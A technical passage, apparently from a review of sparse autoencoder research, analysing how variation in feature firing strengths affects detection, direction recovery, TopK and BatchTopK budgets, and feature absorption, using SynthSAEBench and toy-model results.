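8 (σ² + sum of squared strengths/D) ln(N − k)

The sum of squared strengths divided by D is the interference variance derived above. Strong firings therefore raise the guaranteed minimum for the simple detector, but the limit for the best possible detector does not depend on them. In simulations of the best detector with 20 features, Fletcher and colleagues even found that recovery became easier when the weakest firing stayed the same and the others became stronger, plausibly because a detector can identify strong features more reliably and then account for their contributions.

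The difference is large when noise is small. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the simple detector's guarantee requires about 3,700 dimensions if all firings are equally strong, and about 14,700 if the weakest is half the root-mean-square strength. The lasso needs about 970 in either case, provided that the ratio of the weakest strength to the root-mean-square strength stays above some fixed positive value as the problem grows. These figures are rough because they apply limits for very large problems to one of ordinary size. They still suggest that encoders that read each direction separately have particular trouble detecting weak firings alongside strong ones.

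Exact recovery is a strict standard when firing strengths vary widely. If 50 features fire with exponentially distributed strengths, the weakest typically fires at about 1.4% of the mean strength, and its squared strength is only about 0.01% of the average. In the half-normal data of Simon and colleagues, the weakest possible firing, at 0.5, still has 12% of the average squared strength. A method could therefore miss the exact pattern on almost every exponential input while detecting most of the signal.

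### Learning a direction from its strong firings

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and strong firings contribute most to this. Suppose the inputs on which a feature fires are known, along with its strengths. After subtracting the average interference, the best estimate of the direction is a weighted average of the inputs, with weights proportional to the strengths. Its expected cosine similarity with the true direction is approximately

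1/√(1 + Ds²/G)

Here G is the sum of the feature's squared strengths over all the firings used. With D = 1,000 and s² = 1.25, a thousand firings at strength 5 give a cosine similarity of 0.976, while a thousand at 2.5 give 0.913. Combining both groups gives 0.981, so missing all the weak firings hardly affects the estimated direction, even though they are half of the feature's firings.

A wider spread of firing strengths can help the SAE learn a feature's direction. For a fixed number of firings and a fixed mean strength, G is proportional to 1 + CV², so exponential strengths provide twice as much information about the direction as constant ones. This benefit shrinks if other features vary just as widely, because they then produce more interference.

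### What recovery proofs assume about strength

Proofs that a method can recover an unknown dictionary need assumptions about the coefficients. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) assumes Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, meaning that each is either zero or a draw from a Gaussian. It sets no minimum strength for the non-zero coefficients, and many are close to zero. Their absolute values have a coefficient of variation of 0.76, and 31% are below half the mean.

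The theorem concerns searching for the dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. If the true directions do not overlap too much, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of this sum. The number of samples required grows only slightly faster than the number of directions. As with a known dictionary, the theorem covers arbitrarily weak coefficients because there is no noise. It also assumes as many directions as dimensions, which rules out superposition, and it allows negative coefficients. It establishes only a local minimum, so a search that starts far from the true dictionary could end somewhere else.

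Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a guarantee for a simplified SAE that can have more features than dimensions. Their training method sets a negative bias so that each latent fires at a target rate. Each input is a noiseless sum of a small, fixed number K of features with random Gaussian directions, and any two features rarely fire together. In the simple version of the theorem, every active feature has strength 1/√K, and a large enough SAE learns every direction almost exactly within a constant number of training steps.

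A more general version allows strengths to vary, though the squared strengths on each input must still add up to 1. For each feature, Chen and colleagues define a cut-off h as the highest level, up to 1, that a small share of its firings reach. This share can shrink as the number of features grows, in proportion to one over a power of its logarithm. Most firings can therefore be weaker than h, as long as the average strength doesn't become too small. The theorem needs about this many latents:

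N × exp(b²/(2h²))

where b is the bias and small corrections are left out. With a bias of −3, the exponential factor is about 90 when h is 1 and about 66 million when h is 0.5. The proof thus allows many weak firings, but it becomes very demanding if a feature has no strong ones. Less concentrated strengths also narrow the range of biases for which the theorem holds.

The guarantee covers only the learned directions, so a latent can still miss individual firings. In this set-up, the response of a latent that has learned its feature is about √D times the feature's strength. With D = 1,000 dimensions and a bias that makes an untrained latent fire on 0.1% of inputs, the latent will miss more than half of the firings below a strength of about 0.1, even if its direction is exactly right.

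## Widening the magnitude spread in a benchmark of 16,384 features

An experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provides a test of these predictions. They used SynthSAEBench to train several kinds of SAE on a large synthetic data set, then repeated the training with a wider spread of firing strengths. As the spread increased, every type of SAE learned more accurate directions but became worse at detecting when features fired.

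### The benchmark at its default settings

Two thirds of the benchmark's 16,384 features belong to 128 trees. Every feature above the lowest level has four children, so the three levels below the roots contain 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. At most one child of a given parent can fire on an input. The roots fire most often, and the 5,504 features outside the trees are the rarest.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because researchers expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. These are all in trees and account for about 25 of the roughly 34 features active on each input. The SAE has no latents for the other nine or so, which therefore act as noise.

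Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million inputs. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusted the penalty weight during training until the SAE reached the intended L0. The table shows Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's averages for the default data.

| SAE | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Explained variance at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
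| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The best SAE reaches an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained by logistic regression average 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

A JumpReLU latent could use the same direction and threshold as a probe, so the SAEs' lower scores must come from what they learn in training, not from interference alone. With a mean strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the interference formula gives interference with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If a feature fires on 1% of inputs, the best threshold on a reading along its own direction then gives an F1 of about 0.92. The probes do better, probably because their directions cancel some of the interference.

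A later LessWrong post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), supports this. In it, Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, run experiments on the benchmark with occasional guidance. The resulting SAE reached an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84. One change was to start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number. Another was a second encoding step, in which the SAE subtracts its first reconstruction from the input, scores what remains, adds 30% of those scores to the original ones and selects its latents again.

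An MCC of 0.84 is close to the practical limit for an SAE of this size. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 columns directly on the true feature strengths, and it reached only about 0.87. He suspects that some of the gains are specific to this synthetic model, and results on language models were mixed. When he wrote the post, he had not yet tested the modified SAEs on synthetic models with other properties, so their performance under a wide magnitude spread is unknown.

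### Why matching pursuit reconstructs well but detects poorly

Matching Pursuit SAEs have the best explained variance on this benchmark but the lowest F1, even though matching pursuit should in theory help with weak firings because it subtracts the strongest contributions first.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso investigated this by varying the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for the Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though the MCC and F1 of the Matching Pursuit SAEs fell. They conclude that these SAEs use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves. Each step of matching pursuit can choose whichever column best fits what remains of the input, even if that column mixes several features.

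The modified SAE in Chanin's post shows a milder version of the problem. One extra encoding step improved it, but more than three seemed to make it overfit, which raised explained variance but made the features less accurate. Subtracting strong firings might still reveal weak ones if the dictionary were already correct. The benchmark is harder because the SAE has to learn the dictionary with the same procedure.

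### Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10

By default, the standard deviation of magnitude differs from feature to feature. For the magnitude experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. They trained all the SAEs at L0 = 25 and plotted the results without a table of values, so their written conclusions describe the direction of each change more than its size.

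As the magnitude spread widened, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE. Explained variance also fell at high standard deviations, although Matching Pursuit SAEs still reconstructed best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that highly variable magnitudes make feature directions more prominent but also produce more weak firings, which are hard to distinguish from interference.

In this experiment, the standard deviation is the generator's setting σ. The generator sets negative draws to zero, and the table shows the calculated effect on a feature with a mean setting of 4.5 that nominally fires on 1% of inputs. The calculations ignore the hierarchy. The F1 columns give the best score from thresholding a reading along the feature's own direction, with and without counting firings of zero strength.

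| σ | Firings set to zero | CV of the remaining firings | Interference | Best F1, zeros not counted | Best F1, zeros counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.70 | 2.07 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The calculation is consistent with the fall in F1. Interference more than doubles between the lowest and highest settings because a few very strong firings contribute most of the squared strength. Many other firings become too weak to detect. Even excluding firings of zero strength, the best F1 drops from 0.92 to 0.72, with most of the drop by σ = 2.

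Raising σ by a factor of 20 increases the coefficient of variation only from 0.11 to 0.70. As σ grows, the generator removes more of the distribution's lower end, and the average of the remaining firings rises from 4.5 to 9.9. The coefficient cannot exceed 0.76 however large σ becomes, so for a feature without a parent, the experiment never reaches the coefficient of 1 that an exponential distribution has.

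The rise in MCC is harder to explain. If every feature's average squared strength grows by the same factor, the benefit of a wider spread and the extra interference cancel exactly in the earlier formula for estimating a direction. Greater prominence therefore cannot explain the improvement if the SAE already detects when each feature fires.

But an SAE has to learn this during training, and a wide spread may make that easier. At σ = 0.5, the strongest feature on an input typically accounts for about 4% of the total squared strength. At σ = 10 it accounts for about a sixth, so more inputs come close to showing one feature by itself. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps the SAE find clean directions.

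### Do firings of zero strength count?

Part of the fall in F1 may come from how firings are counted rather than from worse detection. Under Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's definition, a feature fires whenever the indicator zᵢ is 1, but at σ = 10 about a third of these firings have zero strength. If the evaluation code follows the definition literally, no detector can achieve a recall much above 0.67 except by chance. Even with no false alarms, its F1 could not exceed about 0.80.

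The benchmark's results suggest that the code does not count all these indicators. A child can fire only with its parent, so the generator draws each child's indicator more often than its intended firing rate, then sets the child's strength to zero wherever the parent is inactive. If a parent fires on 10% of inputs, this removes about 90% of its child's initial firings. Counting the removed firings would limit the child's recall to about 0.1. Since nearly all of the 4,096 most frequent features are children, an average F1 of 0.88 would then be impossible.

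Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks provides further evidence that the evaluation treats features with zero strength as inactive. The audit includes an ideal SAE whose latents return the exact strengths of the first 4,096 features, and gives its F1 as 1 by construction. Each latent is zero whenever its feature's strength is zero, so an F1 of 1 is guaranteed only if the evaluation treats those cases as inactive. The sampling function in Decode Research's software documentation, *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, returns activation vectors and feature strengths, with no separate record of the indicators.

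The evaluation therefore probably counts a feature as active only when its strength is above zero. The code could correct the indicators for inactive parents and still count negative draws as firings, but only by keeping a record that the documented sampling function does not return. If zeros are not counted, the calculated fall from 0.92 to 0.72 is the relevant one, and the loss of F1 reflects real but weak firings.

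### Other effects of the wider spread

Zero-strength firings affect the experiment even if the evaluation ignores them, because they reduce the number of active features. At σ = 10, about a third of a root's nominal firings have zero strength. A child is inactive whenever its parent's strength is zero, so a feature three levels below a root can fire only if its own strength and those of its three ancestors are all positive, which has a probability of about 0.21. The most specific features therefore fire only about a fifth as often as they do at σ = 0.5.

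The average number of features with non-zero strength falls from 34 to below 23. Among the 4,096 most frequent features, it falls from about 25 to below 17. Since the SAEs still have 25 active latents per input, some latents must fire when their matched features are inactive, or several must share a feature.

Setting L0 too high can reduce F1 even on the default data, where BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have an F1 about 0.09 lower at L0 = 25 than at L0 = 20. A growing mismatch between L0 and the number of active features could therefore explain part of the fall in F1 in the magnitude experiment. Adjusting L0 at each standard deviation would separate this effect from the difficulty of detecting weak firings. The smaller number of active features might also help explain the rise in MCC, because sparser inputs have fewer overlapping features to separate.

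A comment on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a method that tests whether each active latent contributes to the reconstruction and switches off those that do not. It removed about a third of the active latents and, according to the commenter, reached an F1 of 0.989 on the default data. A similar step might be more useful at σ = 10, where unnecessary firings should be more common, but it could also remove real weak firings.

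Parent scaling also increases the spread. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left it on, a first-level child at σ = 10 has a coefficient of variation of about 1.1. If the scaling compounds down the tree, the coefficient reaches about 2.0 at the lowest level. Most of the features that the SAEs can learn would then have a higher coefficient than an exponential distribution, which has a coefficient of 1, even though the root features above them have a lower one.

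This scaling may be why explained variance falls. At σ = 10, each level of the hierarchy multiplies a feature's average squared strength by at least 2.2, compared with 1.01 at σ = 0.5. Variance therefore shifts towards the lowest level, where 83% of the features are outside the 4,096 most frequent. If the SAEs still learn mainly the frequent features, they miss more of the total variance.

Missed weak firings probably contribute less, because at σ = 10 the firings that the best threshold would miss, roughly those below 7, account for only about 5% of a parentless feature's squared strength. Repeating the experiment without parent scaling would show whether explained variance still falls.

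### Why the L1 SAE learned the best directions

At high standard deviations, the L1 SAE had the highest MCC. This is surprising because L1 SAEs have the lowest MCC on the default data, and an L1 penalty shrinks activations and removes weak firings. The result is also an exception to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that Matryoshka SAEs have the best MCC and F1 in all their additional experiments. They write that they are "not sure why this is" and suggest further study.

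One possible explanation is that false alarms affect L1 latents less during training. Suppose a latent has a cut-off of 6 and interference produces a reading of 6.5 when its feature is absent. A JumpReLU or BatchTopK latent can fire at the full 6.5, while an L1 latent that subtracts 6 fires at only 0.5. The training update to a latent's decoder column is proportional to its activation, so the false alarm would distort the L1 latent's direction much less. When L0 is too high, an L1 SAE's extra activations can also be close to zero, where they have little effect on what it learns.

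The L1 penalty may also do more harm when strengths are nearly constant. If a parent and child have perpendicular directions and both fire at 4.5, the penalty is 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 with separate latents but only 6.4 with a single latent along their combined direction. When strengths are nearly constant, the combined latent also reconstructs both features well, so L1 training strongly favors merging them. When the ratio between their strengths varies widely, a merged latent makes larger errors, which favors separate latents more. This could explain why the L1 SAE moved from last place to first as the spread increased.

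The training settings may have favoured the L1 SAE too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the starting threshold and gradient settings of their JumpReLU SAEs to work well on the benchmark, where typical feature strengths are between 4 and 5. These settings may work less well when the average squared strength is almost five times as high. That would not explain why the L1 SAE also beat BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which do not use them.

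All three explanations are untested. A gated SAE would help distinguish them, because it keeps an L1 penalty on the gate but removes the shrinkage from the final activations. If its MCC at σ = 10 matched that of the L1 SAE, small activations on false alarms would be an unlikely explanation. A BatchTopK SAE that subtracts its cut-off from each activation it keeps would also test that explanation, because it would make activations on false alarms small without an L1 penalty.

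## Fixed activation budgets and log-normal magnitudes

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs avoid shrinkage, but they have a fixed budget of active latents, so they keep only the firings with the highest scores. TopK ranks firings within each input, while BatchTopK ranks them across a whole batch. In a synthetic experiment with log-normal strengths, TopK found nearly every feature direction and BatchTopK found almost none.

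### Competition within an input and across a batch

A TopK SAE keeps the k highest-scoring latents on each input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed pooling the scores of all n inputs in a training batch and keeping the n × k highest. Suppose a batch has two inputs and k is 2. Three features fire on input A, at 3, 2 and 1.2, and two fire on input B, at 1 and 0.9. If the directions are perpendicular and the scores equal the strengths, the two rules give these results:

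| Rule | Kept from A | Kept from B | Dropped | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3, 2 | 1, 0.9 | A's 1.2 | 1.44 |
| BatchTopK | 3, 2, 1.2 | 1 | B's 0.9 | 0.81 |

TopK drops a firing in A that is stronger than one it keeps in B, because A has more strong firings than B. BatchTopK drops the weakest firing in the batch, which gives the lowest possible error in this example.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes both methods as adjusting a penalty weight, λ, until the right number of latents is active. TopK sets λ separately for each input, while BatchTopK sets one λ for the whole batch. Under an L0 penalty, a firing is kept if its squared strength is above λ. In the example, BatchTopK's choices match any λ between 0.81 and 1. TopK's choices require a λ between 1.44 and 4 for input A and below 0.81 for input B.

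With a shared cutoff, which features are kept depends on the overall scale of each input. If B's strengths doubled to 2 and 1.8, BatchTopK would keep both and drop A's 1.2, even though A had not changed. TopK would make the same choices as before. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* removes differences in overall scale by rescaling all activation vectors to the same length before training.

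Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did at the same average number of active latents. They did not directly test whether BatchTopK's latents were easier to interpret.

### One threshold at inference

BatchTopK's choice for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which is inconvenient after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest positive activation that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches, and use the result as a single threshold for every latent. If the smallest kept activations in two batches were 1 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.85, and B's activation of 0.9 would pass, although BatchTopK dropped it in the training example. With realistic batches of thousands of inputs, the smallest kept activation should vary much less between batches.

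BatchTopK can drop every feature of an input whose features are all weak. If three features fire at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, none reaches the threshold of 0.85, and the SAE outputs only its decoder bias, as it would for an input with no features. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would keep the first two.

In one trained BatchTopK SAE, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. The inputs with very few active latents were mostly start-of-text markers. Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE uses few latents where there is little information. The marker's activation vector is also the same in every text, so one latent can learn to reconstruct it. This case does not show how BatchTopK treats inputs with many weak features.

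A single threshold also doesn't adjust for differences between features. A feature that typically fires at 1 needs a lower threshold than an equally rare feature that typically fires at 5. JumpReLU SAEs can learn a separate threshold for each latent, but, like BatchTopK at inference, they apply the same thresholds to every input.

### Log-normal strengths in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on their log-normal data (3,200 features in 100 dimensions, 20 active per input on average). The directions are random and the features fire independently. Every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs in one version, while firing rates range from about 0.0003% to 6.3% in the other. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and budget matched the data. The table shows the share of the true directions each SAE recovered.

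| Firing rates | TopK | Other three SAEs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9% | almost none | about 0.67 for the other three |
| Unequal | 43% | 7% to 9% | 0.71 for all four |

With equal rates, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK decoder column with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With unequal rates, all four designs found mainly the most frequent features.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data. They attribute the poor results when features activate at unequal rates to the reconstruction loss, which favours frequent features. Neither explanation involves the spread of feature magnitudes.

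### Whether magnitude spread caused the failures

Every run used the same magnitude distribution, so the experiment cannot show whether the spread of magnitudes affects recovery. TopK's 99.9% recovery shows that this distribution does not by itself prevent an SAE from learning the directions. If the distribution's 0.25 parameter is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the spread is modest, with 90% of magnitudes between about 0.66 and 1.51. If it is the variance, the range is about 0.44 to 2.28.

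Interference is a more likely source of difficulty. Its standard deviation is about 0.48 by the formula derived earlier, so the mean strength is only about 2.2 times the interference (or 2.0 under the wider reading), compared with about 4.7 times in SynthSAEBench at its default settings. For a feature that fires on 0.625% of inputs, roughly 95% of the strengths are below the detection limit of about 1.5. Fixing every strength at 1 would not help, because the limit would fall only to 1.42 and every firing would still be below it.

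These limits apply to an encoder that reads along each feature's own direction, but other linear encoders can do little better when firing rates are equal and directions are random. A rough calculation suggests that if an encoder reading along exactly the right directions kept the 20 highest scores on each input, only about 7 of the 20 would belong to active features, and about the same number would with constant strengths. The TopK SAE may therefore have learned almost every direction and still fired mostly on the wrong inputs. Korznikov and colleagues score only the directions, so their results do not show whether this happened.

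The same calculation shows why explained variance is uninformative here. Choosing the 20 best-matching directions from 3,200 random ones and giving them all the same activation would explain about 63% of the variance. Doing this with the true directions would explain about 68%. The three SAEs that failed reached about 67%. Finding the true directions raises explained variance so little under these conditions that it isn't surprising some designs miss them.

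TopK's success is harder to explain. One possible reason is that only TopK adjusts its cutoff to each input. BatchTopK and JumpReLU share their cutoffs across inputs, as do Matryoshka SAEs built on BatchTopK. The lengths of the activation vectors in this data vary by about 14%, mainly because the number of active features varies. At the start of training, when the learned directions are still random, a shared cutoff would activate about 4 latents on a vector one standard deviation shorter than average and about 37 on a vector one standard deviation longer. These vectors would actually contain about 17 and 23 active features, respectively.

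If this explanation is right, magnitude spread could make the problem worse by increasing the variation in length, though its contribution here is probably small. With constant strengths, the variation would fall only from 14% to 13%. Under the wider reading of the log-normal distribution, the variation would be about 20%.

### Further evidence and a controlled test

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of this experiment or a reply to it. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured recovery by the average of the highest cosine similarities between true and learned directions.

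| SAE | Recovery at k = 20 | Recovery at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK again came first, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's results, in which BatchTopK has an MCC of 0.757 at L0 = 25 and Matryoshka SAEs have the best directions. The two measures differ, and the training settings probably do too. TopK explained 89.7% of the variance with 20 active latents, more than any SAE in the benchmark's results explained with 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results cannot be used to check its lead.

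Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless call TopK's lead an artifact of their simplified data. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with some weights frozen at or near random values remained competitive with fully trained ones. This is weak evidence against TopK, because Korznikov and colleagues argue in the same paper that such tests cannot show whether an SAE has found real features. TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and hierarchical, which is evidence that its lead does not depend on simple data.

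A controlled test of magnitude would fix the directions, firing rates and L0, and vary only the spread of the magnitudes. The standard deviation of the log magnitude could run from 0, where all magnitudes are equal, through 0.25 and 0.5 to 1, where the coefficient of variation is 1.31. Rescaling the magnitudes to keep their mean square constant would also keep the interference constant. The test should measure both the recovery of directions and the missed firings at each magnitude.

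Repeating the test in about 470 dimensions would raise the ratio of mean strength to interference from 2.2 to the benchmark's 4.7. If BatchTopK then recovered the features at every spread, interference would be the better explanation for its failure. A run with all inputs rescaled to the same length would test whether the shared cutoff causes the failure.

### Budgets that do not match the number of active features

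Korznikov and colleagues matched the average budget to the true L0, which is impossible in a language model because nobody knows the true L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of a mismatch on 50 features with perpendicular directions and correlated firings, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every direction. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

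Interference cannot explain the mixing, because the feature directions are perpendicular. An L0 of 5 leaves out more than half of the features that fire on an average input, usually the weakest ones. The SAE can reduce the resulting error by adding part of a dropped feature's direction to the latents of features that often fire with it. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 at this L0, compared with 4.88 for the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the L0 is too small, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

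Whether L0 is lowered or raised during training also matters. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11, but many latents remained mixed when it was raised from 2 to 11.

Too large a budget can also greatly reduce feature recovery. In Bal's 8-dimensional toy network, the share of stored features that a TopK SAE matched closely fell from 100% at k = 4 to 53% at k = 6, 23% at k = 9 and 11% at k = 13, while reconstruction error fell by a factor of about 34. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct inputs well without using the true directions.

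For language models, the evidence on budget size is mixed. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that small groups of latents detected concepts best at an L0 of around 200, and they note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They suspect that a budget of 750 was too large for some latents and too small for others, because BatchTopK gives all latents the same threshold. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

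In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, the average fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when the budget k rose from 32 to 128. The number of latents in the SAE made little difference. Activations closest to the cutoff disappeared on the paraphrase in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest above it in 0.6%.

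This need not mean that a larger budget makes strong activations less reliable. For a fixed set of scores, raising k only adds weaker activations, and including them lowers the average even if the original activations are as stable as before. At high k, some activations are also lost because their scores fall below zero, rather than through competition. Huang and colleagues found that the kth highest score is often negative at high k, so a latent can be among the top k and still be inactive.

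A wide magnitude spread makes it harder to choose a budget, because the true L0 counts every firing, however weak. In the earlier example with 50 active features and exponential strengths in 1,000 dimensions, 62% of firings are below the detection limit. If an SAE had a budget of 50, many of the latents it activated would be false alarms. A smaller budget would avoid some of them, but if firings are correlated, it would also favor solutions that mix features. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision, but they did not vary L0 and magnitude spread together.

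## Two features that fire together with varying strength

A sparsity penalty also changes how an SAE represents features that often fire together. If one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S", the SAE can reduce its total activation by representing both with one latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this absorption. The latent for the general feature stays at zero on some inputs where that feature is present, and the latent for the specific feature supplies the general feature's direction instead.

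They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the main "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder column contained enough of the "starts with S" direction to compensate. Their toy model shows why this happens and what changes when firing strengths vary.

### Both strengths fixed at 1

The toy model has four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, and the SAE has four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four fire independently, the SAE recovers every direction. Chanin and colleagues then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 does, keeping its overall rate at 5%, so it fires on a fifth of the inputs where feature 0 fires.

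As in the earlier example of a parent and child that both fire at 4.5, one merged latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two separate ones. Here the penalty for a joint firing falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41) if the merged latent has the unit-length column (d₀ + d₁)/√2. In a trained SAE, the merged latent had an activation of 1.42 on joint firings, while the general latent for feature 0 had an activation of zero.

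The general latent also has to switch off when both features fire. An encoder row of d₀ − d₁ does this, because it gives 1 when feature 0 fires alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both fire. The latent's decoder column is still d₀, so the encoder and decoder no longer match.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss within a family of solutions, where a number δ from 0 to 1 sets how much of feature 0 the combined latent carries. Their proof does not fix the length of the decoder columns, so the L1 penalty when both features fire falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If the columns have length 1, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The proof does not rule out better solutions outside this family.

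### Feature 0 varies by a tenth

The team then let feature 0's strength vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and kept feature 1 at exactly 1. They published two runs of this experiment.

| Feature 0 | Feature 1 | General latent, run 1 | Combined latent, run 1 | General latent, run 2 | Combined latent, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
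| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.26 |

The general latent now fires weakly on most joint firings, a pattern Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. The combined latent has a fixed column, so it always adds the two features in the same ratio. In run 2, if its column has length 1, an activation of 1.27 adds 1 unit of feature 1 and about 0.78 of feature 0. When feature 0 is at 1.00, the general latent adds the missing 0.22. When feature 0 is at 0.75, the combined latent adds slightly too much. The general latent can't correct this because its activation can't be negative, so it stays at zero and a small error remains.

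The table has no values between 0.75 and 0.90, so the switch-off point can only be estimated. Extending the line through the two positive readings puts it at 0.80 in run 1 and 0.78 in run 2. Run 1's general latent also has an offset of about 0.14, which the decoder bias may cancel.

The description of run 2 gives a variance of 0.1, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.32, but the readings fit a standard deviation of 0.1 better. With 0.32, the combined latent would add too much of feature 0 on about 24% of joint firings, compared with 1.4% for 0.1. The penalty in this model is very weak, so training would be unlikely to produce a latent with so many errors.

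The general latent can fire weakly even when strengths do not vary. Chanin and colleagues also fixed all strengths at 1 and let 5% of feature 1's firings occur without feature 0. The general latent's activation was then 0.67 when both features fired. In a similar run with a penalty four times as strong, it did not fire.

### A wider spread

A simplified calculation suggests what would happen if feature 0 varied more. Suppose the combined latent responds only to feature 1 and adds t units of feature 0 each time. If feature 0 has strength s, the expected loss on joint firings is

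E[max(0, t − s)²] + λ(√(1 + t²) + E[max(0, s − t)])

The first term is the error from adding too much of feature 0, and the second is the L1 penalty on the two latents. A weight of λ = 0.0026 gives t = 0.78 at a standard deviation of 0.1, which matches run 2. In the table, λ stays at this value and only the standard deviation changes.

| Strength of feature 0 (mean 1) | Best t | Cosine between combined column and feature 0 | L1 cost when both fire at 1 | Joint firings with general latent at zero |
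|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 100% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.49 | 1.4% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1.75 | 0.9% |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 5% |

A wide spread should therefore weaken absorption under a light L1 penalty. The best t stays near the bottom of feature 0's range, because any higher value would too often add too much of feature 0. A stronger penalty would raise t. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the two-feature experiment with a wider spread, so the last two rows are untested predictions.

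Absorption depends on how much the ratio between the two strengths varies. If both features always doubled or halved together, one combined latent could represent them exactly, however widely each varied. Parent scaling in SynthSAEBench partly stabilizes the ratio by removing the parent's own variation from it.

### Mistaking the activation for the feature's strength

With constant strengths, the general latent fires whenever feature 0 is present, except when feature 1 is also present. With varying strengths, it detects some of these joint firings and misses others, depending on whether feature 0's strength exceeds about 0.8. This threshold applies only when feature 1 is present, so the latent should easily detect feature 0 firing alone at 0.75.

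Treating the latent's activation as the feature's strength would cause larger errors. In run 2, when feature 0 drops from 1.00 to 0.90 on joint firings, the activation falls by 45%. The activation also ranks inputs incorrectly, because it is 0.22 when feature 0 fires at 1.00 together with feature 1, but is expected to be about 0.90 when feature 0 fires alone at 0.90. Setting the general latent to zero would remove only about a fifth of the feature from a typical joint firing. Measuring the whole reconstruction along feature 0's direction avoids these errors because it includes the combined latent's share (0.22 + 0.78 = 1.00).

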